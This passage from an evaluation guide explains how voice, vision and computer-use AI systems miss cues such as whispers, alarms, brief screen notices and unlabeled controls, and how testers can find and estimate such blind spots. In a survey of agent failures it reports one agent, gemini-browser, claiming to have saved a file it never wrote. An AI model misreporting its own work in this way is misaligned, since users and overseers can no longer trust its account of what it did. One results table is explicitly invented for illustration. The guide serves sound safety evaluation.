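It is safer to have people listen, or to give a text model the written reply and a description of the cue, so it does not have to detect the cue itself. Wang and colleagues used a text model to score the open-ended responses in their study, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

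### Testing with fixed words

The simplest way to test whether a voice system uses anything besides the words is to keep the words the same and change the rest of the audio. The home-care call can serve as an example.

1. Write sentences that do not give the answer away. Show people the transcript alone and ask what they would do. If they would already send help, the words reveal too much.

2. Record the versions. The same person says "I'm fine, you don't need to send anyone" in an ordinary voice and in a whisper. For the alarm, mix the sound into a copy of the ordinary recording, so that the speech is identical. Vary the loudness of the alarm, and place it in pauses as well as under the words. Use several speakers, and include a difference that should not matter, such as an accent. Then play everything through the kind of phone or microphone that callers will use.

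3. Ask listeners how they would respond. Run this as a same-input human test, with the filtered sound if the vendor makes that available. Several listeners are necessary because individuals vary. In Miller and colleagues' test with single sentences, human accuracy ranged from 62% to 100%.

4. Run the system on every version. Start a new conversation each time, repeat each version, and do not hint that tone or background matters. For a transcribing system, compare the transcripts before running the model, as with converted documents.

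The invented results below show how often listeners and a direct-audio system would check whether the client needs help.

| Version | Listeners | System |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voice | 4% | 5% |
| Whisper | 85% | 6% |
| Ordinary voice with smoke alarm | 96% | 55% |
| Ordinary voice with a different accent | 4% | 30% |

The whisper makes almost no difference to this system, although most listeners would act on it. The accent makes the system more cautious, which is also a fault because listeners would disregard it. The system responds to the alarm about half the time. If that figure rises to 90% when the evaluator repeats the test without noise reduction, the noise reduction was probably removing or weakening many of the alarms.

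## Checking what an agent sees of a computer screen

A computer screen combines text, pictures, movement and sometimes sound, so an AI agent that operates one can miss a warning in any of the ways described so far. Two further problems are specific to screens. Many agents work from a list of the screen's elements, which can leave out things that are visible on the screen. An agent also usually checks the screen only between actions, so it can miss a notice that appears and disappears between checks.

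### Screenshots, trees and page code

OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the basic loop. The developer's program sends the model a task, and the model returns actions, such as a click at certain coordinates. The program carries them out and sends back a screenshot of the updated screen, and this repeats until the model returns no more actions. One reply can contain several actions, which the program runs in order before it takes the next screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls this a batch action and gives the example of a click, some typing and then a screenshot. If a message appears after the click and disappears before the screenshot, the model never receives it, and the typing goes ahead anyway.

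Other agents read the accessibility tree, which browsers and operating systems provide for screen readers. According to *OSWorld* (2024), a set of test tasks on real desktops, an entry in the tree can give an element's type (such as button or checkbox), current state and position. On the web, an agent can also read the page's underlying code. Some agents combine these sources. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes a browser tool that gives the model the page's structure alongside the screenshot, so that the model can act on a particular field instead of a position on the screen.

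Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, examined 40 open-source agents. Of these, 58% used only screenshots, 15% used only a tree or page code, and 27% used both. An evaluator has to find out which of these inputs an agent uses, because each loses different information.

| What a person can find | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Page code |
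|---|---|---|---|
| A warning in red | Keeps the colour | Usually keeps only the words | Keeps the words, but the colour is often in a separate file |
| A bin icon without a caption | Shows the icon | May list a button with no name | May contain no name |
| A pop-up that covers a button | Shows the pop-up | May list the button as if it were free | Often lists both without showing that they overlap |
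| Text further down the page | Omits it until the agent scrolls | Varies with the program | Usually includes it |
| Text inside a drawing or a remote desktop | Shows it | Often has one empty region | Often has one empty element |
| A notice that has already gone | Omits it | Omits it | Usually omits it |

Screenshots come closest to what a person sees, but the vendor may shrink them, like any other picture, until small print is illegible. Models also read screenshots less reliably than other images. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 25 models describe pictures packed with detail, and almost all the models did worst on software interfaces.

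*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 long tasks using only screenshots, because accessibility trees can be incomplete or unavailable. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for people. Three frontier models beat people on Linux, but the best model scores on macOS and iOS were 26 and 34 points below the human scores. Gaps in the accessibility tree cannot explain those shortfalls, because no model used one.

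### Gaps in the accessibility tree

App developers have to write part of the accessibility tree themselves. A button that shows the word "Pay" already has a name, but a button that shows only a picture of a bin needs a short description, which developers often leave out. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) counted these omissions in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. They treated an element as needing a description if it had no text of its own and was either an image or something the user could tap or fill in.

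In the newer collection, from 2024, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. Among input controls, such as text fields, checkboxes and switches, 73% had none. An undescribed control still appears in the tree, so the agent can tell that there is a checkbox but not what ticking it will do, though it may be able to work that out from a nearby caption.

These percentages overstate the problem somewhat. Some images are decorative and need no description, and a text field may contain a hint such as "Email address". Counting hints as names lowers the figure for input controls from 73% to 69%. The audit covered only Android and did not test whether missing descriptions make agents fail. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no link between poor descriptions and longer tasks, but the people who recorded those tasks could see the screen.

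Tests built from such recordings may be slightly too easy for agents that rely on the tree. Seventy percent of the icons and textless buttons that people tapped while recording had a description, compared with 61 percent of the others on the same screens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend reporting an agent's success separately for targets with and without descriptions.

For *ScaleCUA*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected screens from six platforms to train agents. They found that some macOS system programs put only limited information in the tree. An agent that relies on the tree cannot detect a control missing from it, even when a person can see that control on the screen. Trees on desktop systems also often lacked some details of the elements they did list. To fill these gaps, the team used software that finds controls in the screenshot.

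Developers also remove entries on purpose, to keep the list short or avoid trouble. The same team's Windows software dropped controls whose names contained words such as "close" or "save", because using them could interrupt data collection. Its Android software dropped elements less than about 15 pixels high. These rules made sense for gathering training data, but similar rules in a deployed agent could remove a "Close without saving" button or a line of small print from its list.

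A tree can also list things that a person would know to ignore. *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason* (2024) shows a phone screen whose tree included background elements that did not respond to taps, and another whose tree left out a menu icon. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind computer users, warns that a web page's tree or code may be incomplete or out of date. Such errors may be especially serious for these users, who cannot check the agent's account by looking at the screen.

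Combining the tree with the picture seems to help. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a tool that uses the tree where it is informative, then text recognised in the screenshot, then the image itself. The coding agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of macOS tasks with the tool, up from 41.1% without it. The gain was about ten percentage points on tasks where programs had useful trees and under six where they did not. The tool also made the agent check the result of each action, so better observation may account for only part of the improvement.

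### How observation failed in 40 agents

Shao and colleagues also studied how their 40 agents failed. From about 2,000 problem reports, they confirmed 99 faults, then looked for each fault in the other agents, which brought the total to 335 failures. They sorted these by the first stage that failed: 88 began with the observation, 104 when the software prepared or accepted the model's next step, 82 when it carried out the action, and 61 when it reported the result.

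The 88 observation failures include three categories. The closest to a blind spot is the "state exposure gap", in which the agent received only part of the screen's state. The web agent SeeAct needed a table column that was out of view until it scrolled sideways. It kept concluding that nothing matched, and eventually stopped. Another agent, UI-TARS-desktop, had to send a greeting on WhatsApp and located the send button correctly. But its own transparent status window covered the button and intercepted the click, so the message was never sent.

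In a "target grounding error", the agent has a valid target but the software ties it to the wrong place or rejects it. The web agent LaVague rejected a control because something covered its centre, although other parts were still clickable. In an "observation hallucination", the agent claims something without evidence. The phone agent AppAgent tried to tap element 70 on a screen with 66 elements, and gemini-browser reported saving a file it had never written.

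The published averages work out to about 35 hallucinations, 39 grounding errors and 14 exposure gaps. Screen information that never reached the agent therefore explains only a small share of the 335 failures. But the classification puts some related problems elsewhere. For example, the agent cua was told that a keystroke had worked before the operating system had drawn the result, so its next screenshot showed the old screen. Shao and colleagues count this as a feedback failure.

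These numbers do not measure how often agents fail in use, because the researchers searched every agent for faults they already knew about. The original reports also depended on somebody noticing a problem. In 119 of the 335 failures, the agent did the wrong thing without a crash or an error message, and such failures are the easiest to overlook.

### When the screen changes while the agent is thinking

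*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that typical agents take a screenshot every three to five seconds and receive no sound. Li and Shi built 100 browser tasks with changes such as vanishing messages, rotating reviews and spoken meetings. Models attempted the tasks first with ordinary screenshots, then with added software that checks the screen about three times a second, transcribes speech and has the model write down what is new. With the software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 82 tasks, up from 38, and GPT-5.4 completed 57, up from 37.

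Closer observation explained only part of the gain. The software also gave the model a list of page elements and a record of earlier steps, and these together accounted for 19 of Claude's 44 extra tasks on their own. The additional screenshots lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 12 points, so taking them more often can hurt some models.

An agent that receives every screen change can still act on an outdated view of the screen. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) divides each step into four events: the screen changes, an observation reaches the agent, the agent commits to a decision, and the application receives the action. The paper then distinguishes four failures, shown here for a notice with a Cancel button.

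| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | The notice opens and closes between two screenshots |
| Stale | The agent decides from an old observation although a newer one is available | A screenshot of the notice arrives, but the model is still working from the previous one |
| Invalidated | The action is right when the agent commits to it but wrong when it arrives | The Cancel button moves just before the click lands |
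| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | The click lands after the notice has gone |

A missed change never reaches the agent through its input. In a stale decision, the agent has received the information but does not use it. An action can be invalidated or late even when the agent perceived everything correctly.

Response time alone does not distinguish these failures. In two of Chen and Wang's trials, the agent clicked 400 milliseconds after the observation, when a notification had already vanished. In one trial, the notification vanished after the agent had committed to the click, so delivering the click faster might have helped. In the other, it vanished before the agent committed, but the latest screenshot still showed it, so the agent needed a newer screenshot.

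Chen and Wang tested agents under three conditions on five small tasks: clicking a notification before it disappears, clicking a moving balloon, typing a code that changes, clicking a button that a banner pushes down the page, and obeying a trading signal that reverses.

- In Paused, the task stands still while the agent thinks.
- In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screens as in a live run, at the same times, but an action that suited the first screen still counts.
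- In Live, the task keeps changing, and the action has to be right when the application receives it.

Each agent first had to pass a Paused check, which showed that it could do the task. A drop from Paused to Replay would mean that the changing pictures confuse the agent. A drop from Replay to Live means that the task's state has changed before the agent's action arrives.

One agent, which used separate models to plan and to locate targets, succeeded in 96% of Replay trials but only 29% of Live ones, although it received the same evidence at the same times in both. Another agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial but failed in every Live one. It identified the notification correctly but took 5.3 seconds to respond, and the notification lasted only four seconds.

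The balloon task shows that an agent can fail even when it responds in time. The agent clicked where the balloon had been in the first screenshot, but the balloon had since moved. Chen and Wang kept the model's answer and all the delays the same and changed only which screenshot supplied the click position. At the higher speeds, the agent hit the balloon in 0% of trials with the first screenshot and in 100% with the latest screenshot available before it committed to the click.

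They also tested whether the agent could solve the problem by restarting its reasoning from a new screenshot. The table gives successes out of 100 with Qwen3.8-27B.

| Change on the screen | Keep the first action | Start again | Update the pending action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
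| Code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Starting again works if the screen then stays still. If the balloon keeps drifting, its new position is also out of date by the time the second round of reasoning ends. When the balloon drifted at 2 pixels a second, starting again turned a click that would have hit into a miss.

The update succeeded so often partly because Chen and Wang wrote a separate routine for each task, programmed to look for the balloon or the code. An agent in ordinary use could seldom predict which part of the screen was about to matter. A new position also does not help when the action itself has become wrong, as when the trading signal changed from buy to sell and the agent had to make a new decision. A warning about deleted files likewise requires the agent to stop and reconsider what it is doing.

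### A three-second notice

Suppose an agent is sorting documents on an office computer when a scheduled clean-up program shows the notice "This will delete all files". The notice has a Cancel button and stays up for three seconds. The agent takes a screenshot every eight seconds, after spending seven seconds working out its next step and one second carrying out that step and capturing the screen.

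If the agent takes screenshots at 8 and 16 seconds and the notice is up from 10 to 13, neither screenshot shows it. The agent's input is then the same with or without the notice (an exact collision), so a better model would not help. As with video frames, a three-second notice that starts at a random moment has a 3/8 chance, or 37.5%, of appearing in a screenshot if the agent takes one every eight seconds.

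Even then, the agent cannot press Cancel in time, because at most three seconds remain when it captures the notice and it needs seven to decide. It could still tell the user what happened or try to restore the files.

Suppose a benchmark pauses the computer while the agent thinks. Only one second of the program's time passes between screenshots, so the three-second notice appears in about three of them. The agent can think for seven seconds after the first one, and the Cancel button will still be there. An agent that understands the notice would therefore cancel the deletion every time in the benchmark, but never in the office, where the notice disappears before the agent can act.

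Few benchmarks would reveal this. Chen and Wang compare 21 earlier benchmarks. Seven use recorded screens that cannot change while the agent thinks, and a late action can lower the score in only four. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) also criticizes two earlier benchmarks that added unexpected events, because the agent could still observe everything it needed at every step. A buyer can't infer from a high score on such tests that an agent will catch brief notices.

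The 37.5% figure applies only when the timing of the notice is unrelated to the timing of the agent's actions. If the agent's click triggers the notice, the notice appears at the same point in the cycle each time. Software that captures the screen half a second after a click will always catch it, while software that waits four seconds for the page to settle will always miss it. The length of that wait, which a developer may have chosen for other reasons, can determine whether the agent receives any of these warnings.

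### Testing the agent on a live screen

For an agent that uses a tree or page code, the evaluator can start by comparing the text with a screenshot taken at the same moment, as for a converted document. The evaluator marks every control or message that is missing from the text, has no name or has the wrong state, such as a greyed-out button listed as available. The evaluator also checks the text for entries that nobody could see or click on the screen. Screens for deleting, paying and granting permissions should come first, since mistakes there do the most harm.

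For an agent that uses only screenshots, the evaluator looks at the resized image and asks what lies outside it, such as text further down the page or a message on a second monitor. The same-input human test works for every kind of agent. For example, if a person who has only the accessibility tree can't find the warning, the agent needs another source of information.

Next, the evaluator puts the same warning in each place where a person would see it, such as in red beside the button, in a dialog box, in a banner, in the status bar, further down the page, in another window or in a message that soon disappears. Each version needs a matched run without the warning. The evaluator should record what the agent did as well as what it wrote, because an agent may mention a warning and carry on.

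*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on web and phone tasks with and without 42 kinds of ordinary disturbance, including pop-ups and delays. All seven completed fewer tasks with the disturbances, a relative drop of 14% to 79%, and safety scores also fell. The completion measure was lenient, since an agent needed to succeed only once in three attempts at a task.

An agent should work around those disturbances, but it should stop when it sees a deletion notice. An agent that closes every pop-up might do well on a test like this and still dismiss an important warning, so the evaluator should include both harmless pop-ups and real warnings and check that the agent treats them differently.

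The final check is to run the interface live, without pausing it for the agent. Some notices should appear at random moments and others in response to the agent's clicks, and they should stay on screen for between about one and sixteen seconds. The evaluator logs the times of Chen and Wang's four events. If no screenshot was taken while the notice was on screen, the agent has missed it, and prompting will not help. If a screenshot did capture it, the evaluator can use the remaining times to tell whether the agent used an older screenshot or responded too late. A paused run of the same task is still useful for comparison, because an agent that ignores the notice even when the screen waits for it has a problem that faster responses won't solve.

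Agents that watch the screen continuously need this test too. By default, Li and Shi's software skips a new picture if fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed since the last picture it kept. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 1% is about 20,700 pixels, while a notice of 300 by 60 covers only 18,000. If nothing else changed, the software would skip the notice however long it stayed up, and the agent would receive it only if an ordinary screenshot caught it. The software's sound channel transcribes speech, so a warning beep would not reach the agent in a useful form. The test notices should therefore be as small, brief and quiet as the ones the agent will meet in real programs.

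## Searching for blind spots that nobody has listed

All the checks so far begin with a feature that an evaluator can name, such as red text, a small tag or a brief notice. Losses that nobody has thought of need a different kind of search. An evaluator can work through a structured list of hazards, mine recordings for collisions, look for changes that a model ignores, or compare the system's output with notes that people made independently. Each method has gaps, but an evaluator can roughly estimate how much is left to find from the rate at which new kinds of failure appear in the independent notes.

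### Working through a list of hazards

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a standard for carmakers on dangers that arise even when every part of a car works as designed. One cause it lists is "the inability of the function to correctly perceive the environment". A circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour, such as low sun shining into a camera, is called a triggering condition. The standard also covers remote staff whose answers affect a vehicle's decisions, so it would apply to the worker who told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals.

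ISO 21448 sorts driving situations into four areas, shown here with invented examples.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: floodwater, once a car has driven into it | Area 1: a dry road with clear markings |
| Unknown | Area 3: a rolling roadblock that no tester has thought of | Area 4: an odd but harmless sight that no tester has thought of |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). Once engineers discover a situation, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2, and they can change the system or restrict where it operates.

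Analysts can find some of these situations at a desk by systematically combining circumstances. *Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Rau, Becker and Brewer, 2019) lists 200 variables for this purpose. Thirty-one hold across a whole region (such as the type of road), 44 are local features (such as bends), 75 are temporary conditions of normal driving (such as rain), and 50 are threats (such as a stalled car). The analyst picks a dangerous outcome and a weakness of the system, then adds variables that could make the weakness lead to that outcome. In one example, a car is using the shoulder of a motorway as a lane during snowfall. The snow hides the lane markings and sticks to the radar that the car needs to find the guard rail, so the car may drift into the next lane.

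Taking one variable from each group gives about 5.1 million combinations. Rau and colleagues keep the number manageable by considering only variables that affect the chosen weakness, so the analyst must already suspect that weakness. They also took many of the variables from US records of fatal crashes, which mostly describe what goes wrong for human drivers. The categories they built on included school zones and construction zones years before Waymo's recalls, but a tester with "construction zone" on a list still has to think of ramp signs, rows of cones and parked police cars.

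A more detailed method comes from the chemical industry, where engineers go through a plant part by part and ask what would happen if, for example, a flow were weaker than planned or ran backwards. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied it to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They followed the information from the light source through the air and the objects to the camera and the software, and listed 52 parameters along the way, such as the transparency of the air. They then combined each parameter with each of 17 guide words, such as "less", "part of" and "faster". For each of the 884 combinations, several experts wrote down what it could mean and what could go wrong.

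The procedure works for other inputs too. The table below applies five of the guide words to a warning on a computer screen.

| Guide word | What it could mean | What an agent could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Less | The warning stays up for one second | All of it, if it falls between two screenshots |
| Part of | Another window covers half of the warning | The word "not" |
| As well as | Two warnings appear at once | The one underneath |
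| Other than | The program shows the warning as a picture of text | The words, if the agent reads only the accessibility tree |
| No | The usual "backup complete" message does not appear | The failed backup |

Testers rarely think of a message that fails to appear, because nothing on the screen draws attention to its absence. Guide words force someone to consider such cases.

The computer-vision list has 947 entries and took nine experts a year to compile, according to a summary by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. Reusing it takes much less work. For example, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) drew on the list to choose eight kinds of image change for testing vision software. The entries are generic, though, so an evaluator has to adapt each one to the task.

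Language models now do some of this work. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, published in July 2026, models from four vendors listed the losses that hardware such as automatic emergency brakes could cause. Their lists varied in how much detail they gave but were the same in substance. A second model may therefore add detail but few new ideas. Since the vendors train on much of the same text, the similarity is weak evidence that the list is complete.

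Simulation can test combinations that no analyst has considered individually. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that creates layouts for a simulator, runs navigation software in them, and flags a layout as Area 3 if the navigation software breaks a safety limit. The layouts place objects on a simple grid, so they suit hazards such as clutter and narrow passages but would probably not reveal that a camera cannot read a handwritten tag.

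### Mining recordings for collisions

Collision mining starts from recordings instead of a list. Software finds pairs that the encoder under test represents as nearly the same but a reference encoder represents as different. People then examine the pairs to work out what the first encoder lost. *Eyes Wide Shut?* applied this method to pictures.

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, did the same for sentences with a system called MultiMon.

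| | *Eyes Wide Shut?* | MultiMon |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder under test | The part of CLIP that encodes images | The part of CLIP that encodes text |
| Reference encoder | DINOv2, trained on images alone | DistilRoBERTa, trained on text |
| Similarity in the tested encoder | Above 0.95 | The 150 highest-scoring pairs |
| Similarity in the reference | Below 0.6 | Below 0.7 |
| Result | 150 pairs, sorted into nine patterns | 14 kinds of failure |

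*Eyes Wide Shut?* used the nine patterns, which include orientation, counting and viewpoint, to test whether larger encoders with more training data had the same trouble. The average score rose from 19.3% for the original CLIP to 39.3% for the best of its successors, but size and data clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and the state of an object. The patterns that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for two language models that used it as their encoder, with a correlation above 0.7, though nine patterns are too few to make that figure precise.

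MultiMon adds a step that generalizes from individual pairs to kinds of failure, which an evaluator can test more widely. Image generators use CLIP's text encoder to interpret requests, so if "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" produce nearly the same numbers, at least one of the two pictures will probably be wrong. Tong and colleagues gave the 150 pairs to GPT-4 and asked what kinds of failure they had in common. Its answers included ignoring negation and confusing quantities. GPT-4 then wrote 82 new pairs for each kind. The researchers counted a new pair as a collision if its CLIP similarity was above 0.88, a level at which about 65% of pairs led to a wrong picture. At least half of the new pairs collided for 12 of the 14 kinds, and at least three-quarters did for seven.

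Most of the discovery came from the mined pairs. When Tong and colleagues asked language models to name CLIP's failures without showing them any pairs, the models named only two of the 14 kinds, and their descriptions produced collisions 29% of the time. The researchers also checked the pictures themselves, without knowing which method had produced each pair. They found that image generators got at least one picture wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% when GPT-4 had worked from random pairs.

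An evaluator can also steer the search towards a particular use. When asked for examples about self-driving, GPT-4 wrote pairs such as a vehicle "approaching a stop sign" and one "ignoring a stop sign". 95% of the pairs were relevant, and 75% collided in CLIP. The test concerned text for image generators, so it doesn't show that self-driving cars confuse the two situations, but the same steps would work on a car's own recordings.

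Mining fails when both encoders have the same blind spot, because the reference encoder also represents the two inputs as similar and the software never returns the pair. Shared blind spots seem to be common. Tong and colleagues took 27 inputs that had caused errors in CLIP-based generators and tried them on two generators with other text encoders. About 70% caused errors there too. They had picked these inputs as striking examples for their figures, so the rate for ordinary failures may be lower.

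Using a reference with different training reduces the overlap in blind spots. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) gave encoders a picture with its true caption and a caption that named the wrong object. One version of CLIP scored the true caption higher 96% of the time. SigLIP, which learns from captions with a different training objective, did so 47% of the time, about chance. Yet a larger SigLIP scored 37.8% on the patterns in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, nearly double CLIP's score. That comparison is biased against CLIP because the researchers chose pairs that confused it, but the two results suggest that each encoder loses information the other keeps, so several references will find more blind spots than one.

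Shrinking a photograph can remove a hazard from it, and then neither encoder can detect the hazard, however differently the two were trained. The reference encoder should therefore get the full-size photograph even if the tested encoder gets a small one. The search can also miss small hazards because two photographs of a machine, one with a warning tag and one without, are almost identical overall. DINOv2 would probably give them a similarity well above 0.6, so the software would discard the pair. Comparing small crops instead of whole pictures should make such differences easier to find.

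The choice of collection also limits which failures the search can find. MultiMon found failures to distinguish past from present only in one set of sentences and failures with numbers only in another. Recordings from the place where the system will work are therefore a better source than a public collection. An ordinary computer can quickly compare the roughly 50 million pairs that 10,000 recordings make, so most of the effort is in having people look at the results.

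If a vendor does not reveal its encoder's numbers, the evaluator can compare outputs instead, looking for recordings that the system describes in the same way but the reference represents differently. This takes more computation because the system has to describe every recording.

Researchers still use the *Eyes Wide Shut?* pairs. *VisualScratchpad* (March 2026) used some of them to find which concepts inside an encoder led a model to the wrong answer. Others use them to test improved encoders. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained CLIP to resemble DINOv2 more closely, which raised the scores of three CLIP versions by only two to three points. But as *un²CLIP* (2025) points out, the original researchers chose the pairs to make the original CLIP fail. A good score therefore shows that a new encoder lacks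 some of CLIP's blind spots, but not which other blind spots it has, so an evaluator should search for new pairs for each new encoder.

### Searching for changes that a model ignores

Mining finds only collisions that already exist in a collection, whereas an invariance search constructs them. Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier whose computation can run backwards without losing anything. Its final numbers consist of 1,000 scores, one for each class of object, and a remainder that the classifier ignores. They took the scores s from picture A and the remainder n from picture B, and ran the network F in reverse:

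x* = F⁻¹(s from A, n from B).

The new picture x* looks like picture B, but the classifier gives it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as picture A. The classifier was about as accurate as standard classifiers of the time. The researchers found the same weakness in an ordinary network by gradually adjusting a picture until its scores nearly matched another picture's.

Every classifier has to ignore some changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If a smooth computation reduces them to 1,000, there are at least 149,528 independent directions in which a tiny change to the picture leaves the output almost the same. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general count as d − r, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent directions that do affect the output. It is useful for a classifier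 to ignore a slight change of lighting, but dangerous for it to ignore the shape of a road sign. Jacobsen and colleagues trace the dangerous cases partly to training, which rewards a classifier for keeping enough information to label its training pictures but not for keeping the rest. If texture alone is enough to label every dog, the classifier can discard the dog's shape.

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to people. Model metamers are different inputs that a model treats as equivalent. To make one, researchers record a network's activity at a chosen layer for a reference picture, then adjust random noise until it produces matching activity. According to Xu and colleagues, Feather and colleagues did this in 2023 with more than a dozen image networks and two speech networks. People could recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers resembled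 noise, and people did little better than guess. Training the networks to withstand deliberate distortions helped most, although none matched people.

A camera is unlikely to record a patch of noise that a network classifies as a bear. Metamers are therefore better for comparing encoders by how much they keep of the information people rely on than for finding particular hazards.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made metamers that matched several networks at once, which took 40,000 adjustment steps. Metamers from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across a picture, remained recognisable even when made from late layers, but those from standard transformers, the design behind most current large models, did not. Other networks judged whether the pictures were recognisable, so the finding is weaker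 evidence of what people would recognise. Requiring several networks to agree also removes the quirks of any single network, which is a drawback for an evaluator looking for those quirks in one system.

These searches need access to a network's internal numbers. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) presents Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that needs less of this access. It produces a batch of pictures with an image generator, runs the tested network on them, and keeps the pictures that differ most from a reference while changing a chosen output score least. It then makes variations of the best ones and repeats the process. In the paper's main test, the chosen score still fell by 34% on average, so the pictures were only roughly equivalent for the network. Searching for differences in the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, whereas searching for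 differences in deeper layers changed texture and pose.

To run this search on a commercial system, an evaluator would need a measure to hold steady, such as the share of repeated answers that mention a hazard, and enough money to pay for a large number of runs. The search also can't find hazards that the image generator can't draw. Tausani and colleagues tested image classifiers, so their results don't show what a current vision-language model misses. An evaluator can do a cheaper version by hand by taking an ordinary recording, making changes that any colleague would remark on, and noting which ones leave the reply the same.

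### Comparing the system with people's notes

Disagreement review uses people to find what a system misses in its ordinary work.

1. Draw a random sample of recordings from the place where the system will operate.

2. Ask people to write down anything in each recording that should affect what the system does. They must not see the system's output, because it would steer their attention towards whatever the system noticed. An open question works better than a checklist, which would limit them to hazards that somebody has already listed.

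3. Compare their notes with the system's output and examine every mismatch. The system may have missed something, the person may have made a mistake, or the difference may not matter.

4. Group the real failures into kinds, such as "hand signals" or "messages that failed to appear".

Human reviewers should work from the fullest record available, such as the original photograph, the unfiltered sound or a continuous recording of the screen. If they receive only what the model receives, they can't find anything that the input channel removed.

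The method is slow for rare hazards. If a hazard appears in a fraction p of recordings, the chance that a random sample of n recordings contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a hazard occurs in one recording out of 1,000, a reviewer needs about 3,000 recordings for a 95% chance that at least one contains it. At two minutes each, checking them takes one person 100 hours, and that person may still overlook the hazard. A second reviewer helps, but both may miss the same faint sound.

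Evaluators can find failures faster by choosing recordings on which two models disagree, or that led to a complaint or a call to a remote worker. Comparing models misses the failures they share, and relying on complaints and calls misses failures that nobody noticed. The chosen recordings are also unrepresentative, so it is worth reviewing a separate random sample and using only that sample to estimate how many failures remain.

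### Estimating how much remains

ISO 21448 requires evidence about situations that testers have never encountered. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios must meet criteria that the developer sets. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes this as making further unknown and unsafe scenarios sufficiently unlikely.

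A rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking can provide part of that evidence. If N discoveries include n₁ kinds that have appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing rule estimates that

chance that the next discovery is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N.

Suppose a review finds 40 failures of 25 kinds, and 10 of those kinds appeared only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 10/40, or 25%. If we remove one of the 40 failures at random, there is a 25% chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 39, because 10 of the 40 are the only failures of their kind. The next failure relates to the 40 already found in much the same way as the removed failure relates to the other 39.

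The estimate is rough with so few discoveries. A common approximation for its standard error is

√(n₁(1 − n₁/N) + 2n₂) / N,

where n₂ is the number of kinds that appeared twice. In this example the other 15 kinds account for 30 failures, so each must have appeared exactly twice. The standard error is then about 15 percentage points, and the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 55%.

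The result also depends on how many recordings the review covered. If the 40 failures came from 2,000 recordings, with at most one failure in each, about 10/2,000, or 0.5%, of future recordings should contain a kind of failure that the review never found. A system that handles 10,000 similar inputs a day would produce about 50 such failures daily, many of them repeats of the same few kinds. The calculation doesn't measure harm, so an unseen kind of failure could be trivial or fatal.

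The rule assumes that each discovery is an independent random draw from the same mixture of failures. Targeted testing breaks this assumption. If a tester finds one missed red warning and then deliberately produces 20 more, the count rises to 60 discoveries and the estimate falls from 25% to 17%, although the tester has learned nothing about other kinds of failure. For the same reason, hazards from a list and pairs from collision mining don't belong in the count.

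Evaluators should also fix the rules for grouping failures before they see the results and apply them consistently, because counting "cones at night" and "cones in rain" as two kinds rather than one can raise the estimate. Kinds of failure that the reviewers cannot detect never enter the count, so a low estimate may only mean that the reviewers keep finding the kinds they are good at detecting.

Moving to a new place changes the mix of conditions a system encounters. A robotaxi company could review recordings from Phoenix until new kinds of failure had almost stopped appearing, but the sample would contain hardly any snow. In Denver, snow-covered lane markings would be common from the first winter, and the low Phoenix estimate of undiscovered failures would not account for them. A new software version can also make the estimate out of date, even if the cars stay in Phoenix. After either change,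 the evaluator has to draw a fresh sample and restart the count, but keep the known failures as tests.

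## Building test cases and judging how much they prove

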